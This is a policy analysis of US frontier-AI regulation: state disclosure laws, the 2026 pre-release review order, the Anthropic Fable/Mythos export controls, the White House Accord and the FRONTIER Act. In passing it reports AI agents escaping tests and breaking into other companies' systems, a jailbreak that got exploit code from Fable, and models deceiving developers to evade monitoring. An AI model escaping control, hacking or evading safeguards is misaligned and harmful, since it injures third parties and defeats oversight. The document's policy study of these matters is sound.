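| What developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
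| Compulsory outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

In its framework, the developer must explain at what point it considers a risk catastrophic, what it does about such risks, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who in the company decides. It must also publish a report on each model before or at release. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

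SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many separate incidents. If Heron gave bad advice about heart medicine to thousands of people, one at a time, the total harm could be enormous without counting as catastrophic.

The incident rules are narrow too. As FPF notes, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. An agent that broke into another company's computers but did no damage might not count. Developers will probably report qualifying incidents to every state by the shortest deadline. If Heron's maker discovers one at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it has until Thursday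 morning to tell New York and Illinois, and it would gain little by waiting until 16 March to tell California.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a current filing with a state agency, and New York has already opened registration. The filing lists the company's owners and contact details, so it helps officials find a developer but gives them no evidence about a model.

### Releasing a model without anyone's consent

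Under all three laws, a developer can publish its report and release the model at the same time. Officials don't have to read the report first and can't refuse it. Suppose testers find that Heron's third model gives real help with nerve agents and that its safeguards are easy to get around. Heron could publish those findings, release the model, and still comply, provided it hadn't promised in its framework to hold such a model back.

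The states' power comes from enforcing what companies write. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general fine a large developer that departs from its own framework. A firm promise not to release a model that reaches some threshold therefore becomes a legal duty. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks in 2025.

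Employees are the most likely to know when a published statement is false. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who report violations. Both states also require developers to tell staff about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. A state could allege several violations at once, and bad publicity may do more harm than the fine, but a developer with a lead over its competitors would be unlikely to delay a release to avoid being fined.

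Illinois goes furthest, because it requires an outside auditor to examine large developers every year. The audits aren't tied to releases, so a model released in February could go unaudited until December. The developer hires the auditor, and FPF points out that Illinois has no system for licensing or supervising auditors.

### Two stricter bills

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that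 posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and a later one up to 30%. If the computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

Under SB 1047, developers would still have judged the risk themselves, without needing anyone's approval, and the attorney general could have sued if he thought they had judged it badly. The largest penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The state would also have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, so the bill set a standard for release without fully shifting the burden of proof to developers.

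Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers. Opponents of SB 1047, including Meta, had argued that it would deter companies from publishing open models, because a developer can't control how people use a model they have downloaded. SB 53 avoids that problem by requiring developers of open models only to describe the risk.

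New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the bar on release and cut the fines by 90%.

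If Heron's maker reported that the model's safeguards against nerve agents were weak, the admission would be evidence of compliance under the present law, whereas the bar in the original RAISE Act would have made it evidence of a violation. Companies therefore have less to fear from candour, which is an advantage of disclosure, but readers of the report can do little with what they learn.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

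The federal government has treated frontier models mainly as a danger to computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. President Trump planned to sign an order on such models in May, then dropped the plan over fears that it would slow American companies. The May order would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, allows 30 days.

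The White House order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult other officials, including the head of the Commerce Department's standards institute. The agencies were to write classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

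The federal review is triggered by test results, while the state laws use training compute. A company can calculate its own training compute, but it can't run tests that it isn't allowed to see, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The tests measure what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than compute, but they cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens could avoid review.

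The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Suppose Heron's maker hands over its third model on 1 March. On 31 March it could give the model to a few banks and power companies, which would use it to find and repair holes in their own systems. The public would get it later, on a date the order doesn't specify. Much of the rest of the order is about defending government networks and setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, so the 30 days seem to be largely a head start for defenders. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release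 and gives no official the power to refuse a release.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a review that took sixty days.

### Fable and Mythos, 9 June to 1 July

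Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

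At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it anywhere, including foreign customers inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

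More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that Sunday to lift the restrictions, and serious talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department began the next day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and, Semafor reported, to an approved list of more than 100 US institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

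*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

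Anthropic described its side of the bargain in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When a model clearly advances what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them. It will also quickly tell the government about serious ways of getting around the safeguards and set aside computing power for official tests. The government obtained these promises, which cover every important future model, from one company while its two newest models were under export controls.

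### The grounds for the controls

Lutnick said in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that could reach foreign military intelligence.

Officials gave reporters a more specific account. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got around its safeguards. The administration then asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. The official's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had approved Fable, unless different agencies told Anthropic different things.

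The other company was Amazon, and the model was Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

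Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the incident revealed little about what made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

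The government has said less about its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said CAISI makes such assessments. But if CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is unclear what assessment justified the order. Officials may have been judging more than this one jailbreak. Someone had found a gap within three days of release, and a more effective jailbreak might have followed before hospitals and banks had repaired their software.

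The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would have made the dispute in June more concrete, though someone would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

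Lawyers doubted that the department had the power it used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some members thought existing law didn't cover it. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

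On 18 June, a group of House members asked the department to identify its legal authority and to say whether officials had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 law requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler replied in July that department letters of this kind don't need the same review by other departments as a licence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted it before the end of the month, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

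### The framework of August 2026

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. It showed the model to officials and, at their request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the process wasn't optimal. The administration cleared a general release in July.

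Soon afterwards, on 3 August, an official confirmed that the formal framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through it with selected companies the next day but did not publish the text. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the meetings.

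By that account, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any intent to restrict them after release. The EU, by contrast, withdraws its exemption for open models once they pose systemic risk. The US exclusion also leaves out the models for which review before release would matter most, since nobody can recall a model that people have copied.

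During the 30 days, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They asked companies to submit models close to their final form. This is sensible because safeguards can change what a model will do, but it also means that the developer has already paid to develop the model by the time anyone objects.

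*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called on 9 September for the text of the White House framework to be published. Large developers had seen the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December. As a result, a small company that expects to build a covered model in 2027 can't read the rules it is supposed to follow voluntarily.

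### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Cato Institute argues that the government has created "a licensing system in disguise", one worse than an open licensing law. Cato dislikes the FDA's approval process but points out that the FDA works under a statute, must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and answers to Congress. Anthropic instead negotiated in private. Nobody published the reasons for the controls or the standard for lifting them, and there was no established way to appeal. Other companies will conclude that declining a voluntary test invites retaliation.

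The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It also warns of favouritism, since officials who help choose the trusted partners could, for example, give one political party's organisation a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a security blacklist. Still, the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with published reasons and court review.

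"Licensing" may not be the right word, for two reasons. First, the controls restricted foreigners' access, so a company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. Second, the government acted after release, on a tip from a competitor, whereas approval regulation in Carpenter's sense relies on experiments that the regulator required in advance. Neither distinction helped Anthropic's customers, since almost no public AI service could verify its users' nationality at a few hours' notice.

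Kessler's testimony weakens the claim that the review is voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer can still refuse the review, but it must then release its model knowing that a letter could arrive at any time, with no published rule specifying what would prompt one.

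The federal government stopped a frontier model within hours, which the EU's AI Office has never done and no American state can do. But officials use this power through private letters, so other developers learn little about what counts as safe, and its use depends heavily on who is in office. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI.

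### The White House Accord and its deadlines

After AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems over the summer, the administration turned to the developers' own controls. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for all AI.

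Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four promises. Each company will adopt internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It will give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. It will bring in outside auditors, and an independent committee of its board will review reports on the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

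The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. According to Reuters, minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the board reviews also have a January deadline. There is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

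Oddly, the auditors start a month before the standards for the controls are due, though they may help write those standards. The accord doesn't tie audits to releases. An auditor could report in February that a company's monitoring is inadequate, and the company could release a new model in March without breaking a promise. Even so, the accord would put auditors into six companies a year before Illinois requires any, and it covers controls on models that companies use only internally, which is where the summer's break-ins began.

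### A lawsuit to stop development

Some critics have stopped trying to persuade the government and have turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders warning that the technology could threaten humanity.

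OpenAI already faces a class action over its agent's attack on Hugging Face, which is an ordinary lawsuit over a past event. Public Citizen is asking the courts for an order to prevent future harm, which would be a stricter ex ante rule than any legislature has passed. Judges can forbid an unfair practice under California law, but a private plaintiff must first show that it has lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the injury is a future catastrophe. The plaintiffs would also carry the burden of proof. The companies can point out that California considered a bar on unreasonably risky releases in 2024, rejected it, and chose disclosure instead.

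## Proposals for a mandatory check on frontier models in the United States

American developers can release a frontier model on the day they publish a report about it, and federal testing before release is voluntary. Several proposals would make an outside check compulsory, but Congress has enacted none of them. They range from requiring a company to get a regulator's permission before training a large model to having the government test each model without the power to hold back its release. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026.

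### Permission to train, permission to release

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 paper that found liability inadequate for the most capable models, outlines approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before release, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after that. Permission to train matters because a thief can copy a model that its developer never releases. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, computer security and record with earlier models.

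According to the paper, such a scheme would be hard to run. A developer might release a model without permission. Someone has to specify what developers must show about a model before release and design experiments reliable enough to show it. The regulator also needs a quick way to let harmless models out of the process, or it will spend its time on them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified work. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1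 million a day.

The bill sets no score that a model has to reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge. But the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year. The bill is perhaps best understood as a way to find out, at the developers' expense, what a licensing law should require.

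### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 that would require developers of the most capable models to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate them before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the requirement would lapse if it hadn't finished by a set deadline. That same month, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and no rule set a date for wider release. A deadline like the one in the blueprint would have given the company some certainty.

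Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is stricter. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. At least one qualified outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the automation of AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

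An official who can block a release can keep the model from the public, while a large fine only makes the release expensive and may come months later. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version of its proposal and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve, so a law could follow the proposal and still have no real veto for years.

When companies draft the rules for their own industry, critics suspect capture, in which the industry bends regulation to its own advantage. One concern is that large firms want expensive rules to keep smaller competitors out. The revenue and spending thresholds mostly address this concern, since a start-up below both would be exempt. Companies just above them would have more reason to complain. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would add little to its costs but a good deal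 to those of a rival that does neither.

Another version is that companies support a mild law to prevent a strict one. This fits OpenAI's blueprint fairly well, because the check it proposes can't stop a release and so would do OpenAI little harm. It fits Anthropic's framework less well, because the framework would let the government stop Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework.

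In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate's leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They insisted that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). Anthropic's framework meets only part of that demand, because the developer would still write its own safety framework and hire its own evaluator.

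### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for comments on a draft of a general AI law, as Obernolte's office described in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's most disputed part was a three-year override of state laws on AI development, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry objected to other parts, chiefly the audits and the duty to share data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

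The sponsors spent seven weeks on feedback and turned the Commerce Department portions into a separate bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, a job the June draft had given to the director of CAISI.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. The introduced text gives the figure as 10 times 26, or 260 operations, which is presumably a typing error. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build a dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

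Developers fall into three classes, and each class also has the duties of the one above it in the table.

| Class | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year to check that it does |
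| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Suppose Heron's maker earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on development in three years. Its third model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the bill applies and the company counts as large. An auditor would check whether the company kept its promises, but nobody outside the company would have to check whether they were adequate.

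A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher class. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest class, and if it used the model only internally, it would not have to report on the model. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering companies that meet either test.

Large developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details. A company meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying the fee, however dangerous its model, even though the rule sounds like licensing.

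### Licensed assessors

The assessors in the top class are independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license. An applicant submits a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

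An IVO would have better access than METR had at Anthropic. The developer would have to give it access to unredacted documents, staff and systems on request, and the IVO would have to disclose any important limits on its access. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the findings first.

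Suppose Heron's maker has grown into the top class, and its IVO reports on 1 March that the safeguards against help with nerve agents are weak. The company has until 15 March to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of that response, and by 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion. The company may still release a new model on 10 March, provided it publishes the model report and follows its own framework.

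A developer could also reject the recommended repairs. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but its list of violations doesn't include failing to make those repairs. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close the gap.

Developers would choose their IVO and pay it. An assessor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008, when they rated mortgage securities for the banks that sold them. Fathom, which has promoted the idea of IVOs, thinks that competition will improve methods and that the threat of losing a licence will keep assessors honest. But competition could make assessors more lenient when their customers are the companies they assess. The licence threat is real, but it mostly applies after something has gone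 wrong. An IVO has little else to fear, because the bill makes it immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

The bill offers some protection against this by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report from Congress's audit office on whether IVOs are independent. It would be simpler for the government to assign the assessors and pay them from a compulsory fee, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends.

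### Benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same threshold for harm in a single incident as California's SB 53, and covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon, attacks computers or commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

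The obvious way to apply the standard is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose an IVO expects $30 billion of benefits from Heron's third model and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it helps to cause a $5 trillion pandemic. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say which IVO is right.

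The rule also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If the benefits were $100 billion, Heron would pass even at 1 in 100. Drug regulators accept the same trade for cancer medicines, but those patients agree to the risk and also receive the benefit. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those beyond what models already on sale provide. That could change whether a model with five close competitors passes.

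The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects more broadly that the test methods for a mandatory check are missing. Supporters of the bill see its lack of prescribed methods as an advantage. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which would soon be out of date.

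That addresses the concern that tests will become obsolete, but there may be no good tests to begin with. The Under Secretary has to find an applicant's methods adequate before licensing it. If no methods are adequate, a conscientious official would license nobody, and the duty to hire an IVO, which starts a year after the first licence, would never begin. An official who was less careful would license assessors whose methods don't work. Even if all went well, the check would be slow to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the department licensed the first IVO that December, existing developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not appear until the middle of 2029.

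### Emergency orders

The bill lets only the Secretary of Commerce stop a model, by suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines imminent as "present or impending". An IVO that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

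The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if he explains in writing why there isn't time. If he serves an order on Heron's maker on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it does so on the last day, he must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market, he must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and he could renew it for up to 90 days at a time with new findings.

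At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information he relied on, and he bears the burden of proof. Under the bill, the product stays on sale unless he persuades a hearing officer, whom he may appoint himself, that the evidence is adequate. In approval regulation, by contrast, a product stays off the market when there is doubt.

The penalties for disobeying an order are much heavier than those in the rest of the bill. Each day of disobedience could cost a developer $10 million, about 18% of daily revenue for one that earns $20 billion a year. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output.

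This procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been in force in June 2026, the commerce secretary could still have stopped Anthropic's Fable within hours. But he would have had to tell Congress within three days, disclose his evidence to the company, and defend it within weeks. He might also have avoided the procedure, because his letter relied on the danger from foreign military intelligence services. A court would have had to decide whether that was a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

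### What would happen to state laws

The July bill would override less state law than the June draft, but the override has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois already require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether these existing laws would remain in force, and companies would surely ask a court to decide.

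The audit provision expressly covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of release. Congress would therefore bar states from creating an approval system, but would not create one itself. A state could perhaps still forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have done, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. States could also still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

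Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that uniform standards are better than fifty different state ones. A single rule saves companies money, but the three existing state laws are so similar that developers would worry little about them. Uniformity matters more if one expects state laws to diverge. The argument against it is that states acted while Congress did not, and could respond sooner to the next incident.

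The change won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and lacks a route for whistleblowers. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows. The July text lets members of the public report serious incidents in confidence. An employee could use this route, but the text doesn't protect employees from dismissal.

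### When the evaluation is unfinished

The proposals differ most when nobody yet knows whether a model is safe.

| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Standard | If the judge objects | If the judge hasn't finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The largest AI projects | A regulator | Experiments show that the model is safe | No training, or no release | The developer waits |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Department of Energy | None for the model; the developer must take part | The developer may release | The developer may probably release |
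| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI | None that binds the release | The developer may release | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, plus revenue or spending | An outside evaluator; the government can step in | No significant risk of catastrophe | The government may block or penalise the release | No waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; IVOs only for very large developers | An IVO; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for an order, the risk must be imminent | The developer may release unless the Secretary orders otherwise | The developer may release |

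Suppose evaluators receive Heron's third model on 1 March and have until 31 March to test it. By the deadline, they have finished the hacking tests, which raised no concern, but are only halfway through the biology tests, where early results look bad.

Under *Certified Safe*, Heron's maker can't release the model, because it needs explicit approval. Under OpenAI's blueprint, it can release the model on 31 March, and could have done so even if the biology tests had finished with bad results. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such deadline. A company that had handed over everything would seem free to release its model at any time, though the department might argue that releasing it halfway through the tests counts as failing to take part in them.

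Anthropic's summary doesn't require the evaluator to finish before release. The government could block Heron if early results showed a significant risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model as soon as it published its report, and the IVO might not cover it for another six months. The Secretary could issue a provisional order only after determining that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and incomplete test results may not support that determination.

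So only one of the five designs makes the developer wait for an answer. The choice of default matters even more when evaluators are short of staff. If one team needs 30 days for each model, it can examine about twelve a year. If developers submitted twenty a year, eight would be released unexamined under OpenAI's rule. Under an approval rule, eight would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the backlog would keep growing.

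A deadline that runs from delivery also rewards a company for sending incomplete files and answering questions slowly. Legislators could reduce this incentive by starting the clock only when the file is complete and stopping it while the company owes an answer. They could also allow one extension for a stated reason, such as worrying early results from biology tests. An approval rule needs protection against delay by the agency, which might never decide because nobody can blame it for a model it didn't allow. Fees that pay for enough reviewers would help, as would a right to ask a court to order a decision.

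### Free speech and prior restraint

A law that makes developers wait for permission would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it occurs. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed publication would damage national security.

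The argument against an AI licence is that a language model produces text and releasing its weights is a kind of publication. Earlier cases about software give this argument some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again.

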